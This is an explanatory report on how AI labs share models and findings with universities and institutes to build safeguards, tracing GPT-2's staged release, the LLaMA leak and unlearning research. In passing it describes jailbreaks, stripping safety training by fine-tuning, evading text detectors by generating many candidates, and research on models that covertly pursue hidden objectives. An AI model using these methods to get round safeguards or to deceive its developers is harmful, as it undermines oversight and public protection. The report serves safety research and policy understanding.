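# Sharing AI research with universities and research institutes to develop safeguards

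## What laboratories share with researchers, and what comes back

AI laboratories, the companies that build the most capable AI models, sometimes give selected outside researchers models, data or unpublished findings that they withhold from the public. They usually do this to develop safeguards, which are measures that reduce the chance or the harm of misuse or misbehaviour. This selective sharing differs from public release, which makes a model or finding available to anyone. OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes an early case. That year OpenAI, later the maker of ChatGPT, held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and formed partnerships with outside researchers in the meantime. By November 2026, OpenAI had agreed to open its own labs to four outside evaluators.

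Both arrangements address the same problem. Safety researchers need access to a system to find out what it can do and how to stop it doing harm, but that access can spread a dangerous capability or a trade secret. For example, an attacker would want a "helpful-only" model, which answers even harmful requests, but people who test for biological misuse often want one too, because refusals hide what a model can do.

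Developers also worry about less obvious leaks. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the probabilities a model assigns to its next word can reveal its size and architecture. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, write that a rival can train an inexpensive imitation of a strong model using only its answers, and that even knowing a model's size gives other developers a target. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* mentions the fear that evaluators will take proprietary information to a competitor. The testing itself can also go wrong. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside partners running cyber evaluations, some of which deliberately lower a model's safeguards, had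 identified incidents in which model activity went beyond the intended boundaries of the test.

### What changes hands

A laboratory shares a model most completely by sharing its weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model without the developer, who cannot take the weights back. Models whose weights anyone may download are called open-weight models. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022 and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after the service opened. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes allowing only credentialed researchers to download weights, but also notes that a licence offers little protection once weights are public, citing the alleged military use of Meta's open-weight models, which the licence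 forbade.

Far more often, the model stays on the developer's servers and researchers send it prompts, usually through an API, an interface that lets their software query the model. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program, for example, gives researchers credits for such queries. Some laboratories also allow fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data, without releasing the weights. Fine-tuning access carries its own risk. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a case in which researchers used one closed model's fine-tuning service to remove its safety training.

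Laboratories can also give outside researchers access to a model's internal computations. As a model turns a prompt into an answer, it produces layers of intermediate numbers called activations, which interpretability researchers study to work out how the model arrives at what it writes. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four evaluators, will analyse model internals during training runs, according to a company statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, another of the four, will see training data and unreleased models so that it can judge whether a model might covertly work against its developers.

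A laboratory can share a finding without sharing the model. Before OpenAI published its open-weight gpt-oss models, it fine-tuned them to be as dangerous as it could make them, to estimate what a malicious user might achieve. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat this, so OpenAI spent several weeks showing its methods and results to outside assessors, whose criticism changed the final procedure (OpenAI, *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, 2025).

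AI companies also learn from outside researchers. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI asked a panel of subject experts to try their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model and score how much its guidance would help an expert like themselves, compared with a novice. An AI company can easily see whether a model answers a question, but it is harder to judge whether the answer would work in a laboratory without people who have worked in one. Researchers also report flaws, often through coordinated disclosure, in which they privately tell those who can fix the flaw and publish after an agreed delay.

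### Black box, white box and the shades between

The standard terms for depth of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs, query a system and analyse the outputs. White-box access is full access to the system, including its weights, its activations, the ability to fine-tune it, and its gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would alter the result. Grey-box access gives limited internal information, such as the probabilities of the next word. The paper adds two terms. With "de facto white-box" access, a researcher can run any analysis on the system but cannot copy its weights. "Outside-the-box" access covers the source code, documentation, training data and internal test results surrounding the model.

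A researcher with black-box access can run sets of test questions and search by hand for jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat the safeguards. Much red-teaming, which means trying to make a system fail or do harm so that someone can fix the weakness, requires only this access. With gradients, a program can search for jailbreaks systematically. Access to activations allows interpretability work and attacks on the model's internal state, and fine-tuning can bring out abilities that the model doesn't show in ordinary use.

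Researchers disagree about what counts as grey-box or white-box access. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning as a white-box technique, whereas Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning on a researcher's own data as grey-box and only fine-tuning with a custom training objective as white-box. Readers therefore learn little from a statement that an evaluator had "grey-box access" unless the permissions are listed.

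Researchers also disagree about how much the deeper forms of access add. Critics of relying on black-box tests argue that nobody can test every possible input, so the results depend on which prompts the tester thought of. Casper and colleagues cite jailbreaks and hidden backdoors that such tests missed. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes black-box access as the necessary minimum, and argues that it has real merits because it works on any kind of model and shows the behaviour that users will meet.

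In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and the number of layers it could see in the audited model. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than access to the internals when the task was to estimate whether a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into classes) treated two groups differently. Access to the internals was decisive for catching a developer who reported a false response to a query. When the task was to detect lies by language models, seeing one hidden layer rather than none made the crucial difference, and seeing more layers did not always help with kinds of lie that were absent from the auditor's training.

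These were simulations, two on small classifiers that the researchers had built and the third on four open-weight language models, so the exchange rates will not carry over directly to a frontier system. But they do suggest that a laboratory unwilling to open its model could sometimes offer more queries instead, though this will not always be enough. In an auditing game that Goyal and colleagues cite, a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team with only an API failed to. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists how to match access levels to evaluations as an open problem.

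### Bucknall and Trager's taxonomy

Bucknall and Trager classify access to language models by what a researcher is permitted to do. Their taxonomy has five categories, which divide into 19 permissions.

| Category | What the researcher can do | Research that leans on it most |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Send prompts automatically and collect replies; see the probability of each next word; change the rule by which the system picks words | Evaluation; robustness, for the probabilities |
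| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples, with a custom objective, or by reward | Alignment; robustness |
| Inspecting | Read weights, activations, gradients and other internal values | Interpretability; robustness, for the gradients |
| Modifying | Change internal values while the model runs and watch what happens to the output | Interpretability |
| Meta | See training data, snapshots from different stages of training, families of related models, and facts about design and training | Alignment; evaluation |

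Alignment research here means work to bring a system's behaviour closer to what its users want. Robustness research is work to make systems withstand unusual or hostile inputs, and evaluation measures what a model can do and how safe it is.

To see which permissions researchers had used, Bucknall and Trager collected 66 safety papers published from 2020 to early April 2023. In 32 of them, the researchers studied a model that they or their own organisation had built. Another 22 used open-source models, six used an API, and six used a mix of these. Of the 37 company papers, 26 relied on in-house models, compared with one of the 18 academic papers. Ten of the academic papers used open-source models. A third of the evaluation papers relied on an API alone, but none of the alignment or interpretability papers did.

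The collection began with the publications of five AI organisations and grew by following citations from them, so it probably overstates the share of in-house work. The pattern by field looks more reliable because it follows from the methods. For instance, almost three quarters of the alignment papers involved fine-tuning a model, which someone who can only send prompts cannot do.

Twelve researchers described the consequences in interviews. Seven, all with academic posts, said that access often decided which projects they took on. Others complained about missing information. In one example from the paper, an author had attributed a model's odd behaviour to its training on human feedback, then learned after publication, from several credible sources, that the model had never had such training.

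In 2023, interviewees described the best downloadable models as borderline for studying abilities that appear only in the largest systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, so universities can now study far more. However, researchers cannot use an open model to examine a particular laboratory's unreleased system or the filters around it. Outsiders still mostly get black-box access to these, at the developer's discretion, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

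### Who receives access, and on what terms

University researchers usually get credits or accounts. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes that offer academics frontier models or computing power for science in general, not only for safety work. Nine stated who was eligible, but six did not say how long access would last. Lavinda herself had won a 25-seat workspace at one US university, but 18 days after a request for permission to use it, the only response was an automatic ticket. This is a single case, but it shows that winning an award does not guarantee usable access. Academics who test a public product without an agreement also risk the company suspending or suing them. Some have asked for a safe harbour, a promise to do neither to people who test in good faith.

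National laboratories are state-funded research sites, such as those of the US Department of Energy. Their staff may hold classified knowledge about weapons that no AI company could lawfully gather. Government institutes are newer bodies set up to study AI, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In August 2024 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI, Anthropic To Share AI Models With US Government*. Independent research organisations, such as the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, specialise in testing models. Some of their staff now work inside AI laboratories as embedded assessors, under agreed terms and with what *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues,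 2026) calls "employee-like access".

Nearly all of the deeper arrangements require confidentiality. OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors. Assessors may use their work in academic publications, but must first submit it for written approval. The outputs of an unreleased model are confidential, as is anything the assessor discovers by using it. In one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, which stay covered for as long as they remain secret. OpenAI offers to pay assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the result.

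Time is often the main limit on outside evaluations. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as the appropriate minimum for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In that time, evaluators can run existing tests but can rarely design new ones.

Holders of sensitive data or code usually choose recipients through managed access, releasing material only to applicants whose identity and purpose they have checked. Bucknall and Trager suggest a graded version for models, in which the most trusted researchers get the deepest access and nobody gets more than their project needs. *Beyond Release* (2025) warns that a developer that picks people from fields it already considers urgent may miss contributions it did not foresee.

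### Five kinds of safeguard

The safeguards developed through this work act at different points. Detectors identify AI-generated material after it has left the system; OpenAI worked on automated detection of GPT-2's text during the 2019 release. Filters act earlier, on what users type or what the model writes back, and most are classifiers trained to separate harmful from harmless text. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that the company trained its classifiers further in response to some of the flaws UK AISI reported.

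When researchers find stronger attacks, they give the developer better examples of failure to train the next version of the model on. The developer can also leave the model unchanged and limit its interface, restricting who may use it or for what. Google's image-recognition service, for example, could identify only the faces of a fixed set of celebrities, and Google controlled which customers had the feature.

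The remaining kind of safeguard lies outside the AI system. Companies that make DNA to order can screen the sequences their customers request, and better screening helps whether or not a customer used an AI model to design the sequence, and regardless of which model it was. How much a safeguard depends on the model affects how long it lasts. Someone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters and interface limits, and can often undo its safety training cheaply. This doesn't affect DNA screening, and a detector may keep working, at least until someone alters the model to evade it.

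### Structured, staged and public release

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave the now-standard definition of structured access as "a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user", which the developer sets up by technical and often bureaucratic means. Use controls prevent harmful use through software design or procedures such as vetting customers. Modification and reproduction controls stop the user from getting round those limits by altering the system or building a copy. The user can use the system without getting the information needed to reproduce it, and the developer can monitor use, limit it and later withdraw access.

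In a staged release, a developer publishes smaller or weaker versions first, studies their effects, and uses what it learns to decide about the next version. GPT-2 came out this way, in four sizes over nine months. Public release means making a model or finding available to anyone, as a service or as files to download.

The terms overlap because they describe different aspects of a release. A chatbot that anyone may sign up for is a public release, and it is also structured access if the company keeps the weights private and enforces its rules. A staged release may end with every file on the open internet, as GPT-2's did, or stop partway if the developer finds something alarming at an early stage. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer enforce either of Shevlane's two kinds of control on the copies.

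## GPT-2, 2019: four university partners and a staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model continues a user's text in the same style, so someone who types the opening of a made-up news report gets back a full report with invented details and quotations. OpenAI published a paper and the smallest of the model's four versions, but withheld the other three because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading news articles, abusive social media posts and spam. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large AI models, describes the decision as an attempt to buy time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

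OpenAI did not decide to release the model in stages until May, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). The four versions differ in their number of parameters, or weights. The version OpenAI published in February was 8% of the size of the full model.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
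| February | 124 million | The paper describing GPT-2 |
| May | 355 million | A dataset of text written by the larger versions, and a simple first detector |
| August | 774 million | A technical report, and a model-sharing agreement for other organisations to reuse |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector |

### The partners and their agreement

In August OpenAI named four partners that were studying both the new 774-million-parameter version and the unreleased full model. Cornell University was studying how easily AI-generated disinformation fools people. A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies was looking at how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon was building tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin was studying whether software could still detect GPT-2's text after someone fine-tuned the model.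 OpenAI said the partners' findings would influence whether it released the full version.

Each partner signed an agreement, and OpenAI summarised the main terms in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. A partner could use the model free of charge, but only for internal research of a kind OpenAI had approved. It could not pass the model to anyone else or make money from it. It had to keep OpenAI informed about its work and get OpenAI's approval before publishing research on the model. OpenAI's later contracts with outside assessors also require its approval before publication.

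These terms give the developer considerable power over people who are supposed to examine its product. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggests that a neutral board should choose who gets early access during a staged release, partly because researchers may otherwise think they will lose access if their results are unflattering. OpenAI had no such board in 2019, and it was closely involved in the best-known partner research. Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020), in *All the News That’s Fit to Fabricate*, disclose that OpenAI gave them early access under a non-disclosure agreement and that Brundage worked for OpenAI. This doesn't show that anyone distorted a result, but it does mean that the study was not an independent check on the company.

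### Cornell's surveys

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell tested whether GPT-2 could write believable news about foreign policy. They gave it the first two paragraphs of a New York Times article about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, generated 20 continuations and picked the three most convincing. In an online survey, about 500 people read the same two opening paragraphs, followed by either the rest of the real article or one of the three generated texts.

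Of the people who read the real article, 83% called it credible, compared with 72% for the most successful generated text and 58% for the least successful. These figures come from the pair's own account, first published in Foreign Affairs and reprinted in Majalla as *Not Your Father's Bots*. About a quarter of those who read the real article said they would share it on social media, and about the same proportion said so of the least credible generated text.

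Each text had about 125 readers, so the 11-point gap between 72% and 83% has a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way. The 72% is also the score for the best of three texts that the researchers had picked from 20. They selected texts this way because a propagandist would also throw away bad ones, such as a rejected story that switched from Kim Jong Un to Easter cakes and chocolate chip pancakes. The survey therefore shows that a person working with GPT-2 could produce a news story that most readers believed, but not that GPT-2's typical output was nearly as believable as the New York Times.

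Cornell ran similar surveys for the two larger versions, again with about 500 people each. In November OpenAI reported the results as credibility scores out of 10:

| Version of GPT-2 | Credibility score |
|---|---|
| 355 million parameters | 6.07 |
| 774 million parameters | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 6.91 |

OpenAI gave the small increase from 6.72 to 6.91 as a reason for being more inclined to release the full model. However, according to the methods appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate*, the smallest of the three versions always had two sentences of the real article to work from, while the larger versions sometimes had only one. The larger versions therefore faced a harder test, and the scores may understate how much better they were.

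Cornell's scores also don't measure one of the main advantages of a larger model, because the best texts were picked by hand. If a larger model writes fewer nonsensical stories, a propagandist spends less time sorting them, even if the best stories are no more believable. For someone who wants to publish thousands of articles, the time saved could matter more than a fifth of a point of credibility.

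The finished paper, which appeared a year after OpenAI released the full model, also tested whether generated news changes people's minds. The researchers took immigration stories from the Huffington Post, Fox News and the Associated Press and used GPT-2 to generate versions of them. Readers saw either the original, the GPT-2 version, or the GPT-2 version with a disclaimer that an AI had written it. None of the stories shifted attitudes to immigration. Kreps and colleagues say in their summary that text that sounds credible does not necessarily persuade, at least on the topics they studied.

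The disclaimer, the closest thing to a safeguard in Cornell's work, had uneven effects. It made the Huffington Post story less credible to Democrats but did not change their view of the Fox News story, which they already distrusted. Republicans readily accepted that a machine had written the Huffington Post story. Using a disclaimer also depended on someone knowing which stories were generated, and readers are poor at working this out. Kreps and McCain wrote in *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, published by Brookings, that people can notice factual and grammatical errors in a generated story and still believe it.

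### Middlebury, Oregon and Texas

The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on material from four ideological positions: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The resulting models could write propaganda for each of them. Fine-tuning thus got around a limit of the ordinary GPT-2, which took its topic and tone from the prompt and was hard to steer into arguing for a particular view.

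Middlebury also tried automated detection on the propaganda. Detectors were often wrong about individual texts, but the researchers concluded that they could still give experts reasonable grounds to suspect that someone was using a text generator. This is less contradictory than it sounds. Suppose that a detector flags 5% of human texts and only 40% of generated ones. It would be useless for judging a single post. But if an account had published 100 posts and the detector flagged 40 of them instead of the expected five, an analyst would have good reason to look more closely. (These figures are only an illustration.)

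Oregon and Texas contributed less to the release decision. OpenAI's final report describes what they set out to do but gives no results from either. Oregon was developing "bias probes", tests designed to bring out a model's prejudices. Meanwhile, OpenAI ran its own small check for gender, race and religious bias and put the findings in a model card, a short document describing a model's known problems to users. OpenAI acknowledged that this check was not comprehensive.

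The Texas team asked whether detectors would still recognise GPT-2's text after someone fine-tuned the model on a specialised subject, and whether a detector built for one language model would work on another. Both questions matter for safeguards because an attacker can choose which model to use and how to alter it. OpenAI had already found that fine-tuning made detection less accurate.

### How the detector worked

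The main safeguard to come out of the release was a detector that OpenAI built in-house to estimate how likely it was that a piece of text came from GPT-2. OpenAI made it by fine-tuning RoBERTa, an existing language model better suited to analysing text than to writing it. The training data combined output from the full GPT-2 with web pages from the collection on which OpenAI had trained GPT-2.

The detector's accuracy depended heavily on how GPT-2 had picked its words. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and a separate rule chooses among them. Some rules allow only likely words and others sometimes allow surprising ones, which leaves different statistical patterns in the text. OpenAI found that a detector was more reliable when its training examples came from several such rules. It also found that text from larger versions of GPT-2 was harder to detect, but that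 training on this text made a detector more accurate.

The detector was about 95% accurate when OpenAI tested it on an even mix of human text and text from the full model, so it mislabeled about one text in 20. OpenAI did not say how many of these errors were human texts flagged as machine-written and how many were machine texts the detector missed. It said that 95% was too low for anyone to rely on the detector alone.

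To see why, assume that the errors split evenly, so that the detector catches 95% of machine-written texts and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If *p* is the share of texts that a machine wrote, then the share of flagged texts that are really human is

0.05 × (1 − *p*) ÷ [0.05 × (1 − *p*) + 0.95 × *p*].

For a batch of 10,000 texts, this gives:

| Machine-written share | Machine texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Share of flagged texts that are human |
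|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 5% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 32% |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 84% |

On a website where one text in 100 is machine-written, five out of six texts the detector flags would therefore be human-written. The detector performs as well here as in OpenAI's test, but there are so many more human texts that even a small error rate produces more false flags than correct ones. The same problem affects filters that look for rare misuse in chatbot conversations.

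The missing false-alarm rate also matters a great deal, because detectors with the same accuracy can make very different errors. A detector with 95% accuracy on an even mix of human and machine texts could miss 10% of the machine texts and never flag a human one, so every accusation would be correct. It could also catch every machine text but flag 10% of human ones, and then 91% of its accusations on the same website would be false.

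OpenAI had estimated in August that a detector in real use would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. At 99.9%, with errors again split evenly, humans would have written about 9% of the flagged texts on that website, compared with about 1% at 99.99%. OpenAI therefore recommended combining detectors with human judgment, public education and metadata, such as which account posted a text and when.

### What outsiders did without a partnership

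Researchers with no access to the withheld model made at least as much progress on detection as the partners did. GLTR, a tool from researchers at Harvard and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, used the small public version of GPT-2. It colours each word of a text by how highly the model would have ranked it as the next word. Machine-written text tends to consist of highly ranked words, whereas people choose unexpected words more often. In the researchers' test, the colours raised the share of fake texts that untrained readers could spot from 54% to 72%.

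A team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built its own fake news generator, Grover, with a design similar to GPT-2's. The team found that the best of the other detectors it tried distinguished Grover's articles from real news with 73% accuracy, while a detector built from Grover reached 92%. The researchers took this as an argument for releasing strong generators publicly, although they initially withheld their own largest version.

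Much of the partners' work did not need the withheld model either. Kreps and McCain produced the 72% result with the public version of GPT-2, as they acknowledged. OpenAI still cited it in August as partner research that made the company more cautious about releasing language models. Middlebury's researchers needed weights they could fine-tune, but OpenAI's report does not specify which size they used, and two mid-sized versions were public by August. Cornell's survey on the 1.5-billion-parameter version most clearly required special access, and it produced the 6.91 credibility score that OpenAI used in deciding to publish.

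The dataset that OpenAI published in May also let anyone train a detector on text from the larger versions of GPT-2 without having their weights. This was a sensible compromise, but a limited one. Researchers need the model itself to try a new rule for picking words, or to find out how fine-tuning affects detection. Attackers also need the model to make these changes.

### The copy from Brown University

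Withholding a model protects the public only until someone else publishes a similar one. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. None had published a version as large as the full model. Among them, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had decided against releasing a large version, and the Grover team had adopted a staged release. OpenAI saw this as evidence that laboratories could coordinate on publication without rules requiring it.

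The coordination broke down within days, when a group at Brown University released a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 in late August that anyone could download. The group included Vanya Cohen, who had only recently finished a master's degree. In their post, *OpenGPT-2: We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argue that OpenAI's strategy depended on such models being difficult to replicate, an assumption they rejected.

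Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it prevented copying, because models of this kind were the best available tools for recognising their own output. The Grover results support the claim about detection. The claim about withholding is harder to judge, because OpenAI's dataset and the smaller versions had already given detection researchers a good deal to work with, and a full-sized copy took about six months to appear in public.

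Others cared more about the precedent. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, doubted that a staged release was much use for a model so easy to copy, but thought it might give later developers an alternative to publishing everything at once. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, said the field would need historical examples of how to handle risky research and that OpenAI was trying to create one.

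It's difficult to say whether those six months prevented any harm. By November, OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse, only some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing. But it admitted that it could not be aware of every threat. The lack of misuse could also mean that GPT-2 was never very useful to criminals.

### The final release, and the case against it

OpenAI released the full model on 5 November 2019, saying it wanted to help people detect GPT-2's output. It also wanted to complete the staged release as a test case for other developers, and by then other groups had already released larger language models. The release could help with detection because OpenAI had found that detectors improve when they train on text from larger models. With the weights, researchers could generate as much of that text as they liked, in any style and with any rule for picking words.

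Attackers could fine-tune the released weights, which makes the model's text harder to detect, and use the released detector to check each text before publishing it. If the detector misses 5% of GPT-2's output, for instance, an attacker who generates 20 versions of a story can expect about one of them to pass. A program can generate and check the versions, so this takes very little effort. OpenAI conceded in its announcement that publishing the detector would help adversaries evade it, but published it anyway to support research on detection.

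Releasing the original was reasonable. Brown's copy had been available for more than two months, so withholding the original would have hindered few attackers, and releasing it gave defenders a better detector. The argument is much weaker for a model that nobody else has copied. Publishing such a model's weights gives attackers a new generator and defenders a way to detect it, but the detector may not be good enough to offset what attackers gain.

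### Text detection since GPT-2

OpenAI predicted in 2019 that AI-written text would get harder to detect as models grew, and its next detector seemed to confirm this. OpenAI released that classifier in January 2023, soon after launching ChatGPT. In the company's own tests, it caught only 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. OpenAI withdrew it six months later because of its low accuracy.

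Commercial detectors have since done much better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three of them with an open-source detector based on RoBERTa, the model OpenAI used for its 2019 detector. The best commercial product, Pangram, almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse, even on short passages and on text run through software designed to disguise it. The RoBERTa detector flagged far too much human writing to be usable. Text from large modern models can therefore be detected, at least until someone finds a better disguise, but a detector from one generation of models can't be trusted on the next.

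Even a very good detector leads to some false accusations. A university that checks 10,000 honest essays with a false-alarm rate of 1% will wrongly accuse 100 students, and the rate may be higher for kinds of writing the detector's makers did not test.

Developers can also mark text as their models write it. Google's SynthID-Text, which the company made public in 2024, slightly adjusts the model's word choices to create a statistical pattern, or watermark, that a matching program can recognise. This avoids having to guess from style alone, but heavy rewriting weakens the watermark, and the method works only if whoever runs the model leaves watermarking switched on.

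## LLaMA, 2023, and the safeguards built on open-weight models

OpenAI shared the full GPT-2 with four partners before releasing it. Meta tried selective sharing with a much wider group when it announced its language model LLaMA on 24 February 2023. Academics anywhere in the world could apply for access, as could people at government bodies, civil society organisations and industrial laboratories. Meta considered applications case by case, and its licence allowed only non-commercial research.

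Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) gave safety as one reason for sharing the model. Most researchers could not afford to train or run the largest models, which had slowed work on problems such as bias, toxic text and misinformation. LLaMA came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, and the smaller ones needed far less computing power. Approved applicants received the model weights.

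### The leak

On 3 March, a week after the announcement, someone posted a torrent of LLaMA on the message board 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. A torrent lets people download a large file in pieces from one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Meta sent takedown requests to websites hosting copies, but 4chan users said they were already running LLaMA on their own computers.

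In June, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how this had happened. In the letter, which Hawley's office published as *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), they said that Meta's vetting seemed to have been minimal and that the model was now "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight".

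Stricter vetting might have delayed the leak, but it probably couldn't have ruled one out. Checking an applicant's identity and purpose doesn't show what the applicant will do with the weights, or whether someone will steal them from the applicant's computer. One leak was enough to make the weights public, and the chance of a leak rises with the number of recipients.

If Meta had run LLaMA only on its own servers, it could have closed an abuser's account, added a filter for every user, or switched the model off. It could do none of this to a copy on someone else's computer. A takedown request may persuade a website to delete its copy, but anyone who has already downloaded the file can post it again. Developers who publish weights on purpose can't recall them either. OpenAI can publish a safer model than gpt-oss, but it can't make anyone delete gpt-oss. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report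 in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of altered versions of gpt-oss, with the safety training removed, appeared after its release in 2025.

### Meta's policy after the leak

Despite the leak, Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, and for about two years afterwards anyone could download its main models for free and modify them. Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* attributes Meta's later change of strategy to the poor reception of Llama 4 in 2025. When Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026, it kept the weights private and ran the model mainly inside its own products, Fortune (2026) reported. Since then, Meta has released both open and closed models.

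| Date | Model | Who could get the weights |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Approved researchers, until the leak |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Anyone |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Nobody outside Meta |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer, 30 billion parameters | Anyone |
| 12 October 2026 | Wonder and Wonder Full | Nobody outside Meta |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open, 816 billion parameters | Anyone |

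Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, said that for security and performance reasons the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Its open-weight model, Muse Spark Open, still has more than 12 times as many parameters as the largest LLaMA, and CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports that it can run on two desktop computers.

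The choice between open and closed weights also determines which safeguards remain in place. In April, Meta credited Muse Spark's refusals on biological and chemical weapons to filtering the training data, safety training, and guardrails in the system around the model. The guardrails do not come with downloaded weights. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, which covers a later version of the closed model, says that tests without safeguards could not rule out "high risk" in chemistry and biology for either version.

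Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because users can modify open-weight models, and said the model had met its criteria for release, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026). The US government was unlikely to check this, because it had told developers in August that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, according to two people familiar with the discussions cited in The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). Much therefore depends on whether safety training and data filtering still work after someone alters the weights. Academics have studied this question for several years, mostly using open-weight models.

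### Unlearning and the WMDP benchmark

Safety training usually teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but the model still has the knowledge needed to answer them, and a jailbreak can bring it out. Unlearning is meant to remove that knowledge. To do this, researchers need a way to measure dangerous knowledge, and until 2024 the AI companies kept most of their tests for it private.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a public test of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry (later descriptions give 3,668). Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Because a public list of questions about building weapons would be dangerous, the questions cover knowledge that is closely related to hazardous knowledge or a precursor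 to it. The team held back 122 biology questions that it judged too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on these as on the public ones, which is reasonable evidence that the public questions measure what they should.

The same team developed an unlearning method called CUT, whose successor is known as RMU. It works on a model's activations:

1. The researchers give the original model two prompts, one describing it as a novice at a subject such as bioterrorism and the other as an expert. They subtract the expert activations from the novice ones. The result, *h*, is a direction that stands for not knowing the subject.
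2. They give a copy of the model hazardous text and train it so that its activations move from the original's values in the direction of *h*.
3. They also give the copy harmless text, from Wikipedia, and train it to keep its activations the same as the original's.

Training minimises the sum of two errors:

‖*A′*(hazardous) − [*A*(hazardous) + *c* × *h*]‖² + *α* × ‖*A′*(harmless) − *A*(harmless)‖²

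Here *A* is the original model's activations and *A′* is the copy's. The number *c* sets how far to push, and *α* sets the weight given to preserving everything else. The researchers found they needed to adjust only three of the model's layers.

The researchers tried CUT on two open-weight models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B. Random guessing scores 25% on both the WMDP questions and MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

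| | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5% | 29.3% | 76.3% | 30.9% |
| WMDP computer security | 42.9% | 24.9% | 45.8% | 29.2% |
| MMLU | 58.5% | 57.0% | 72.9% | 69.0% |

Zephyr's overall MMLU score fell only slightly, but the model lost more in subjects close to the unlearned material. It kept its knowledge of college biology but lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which doctors and security staff need. Li and colleagues suggested combining unlearning with selective sharing, so that a company could serve the unlearned model to the public and the full one to approved users such as virologists.

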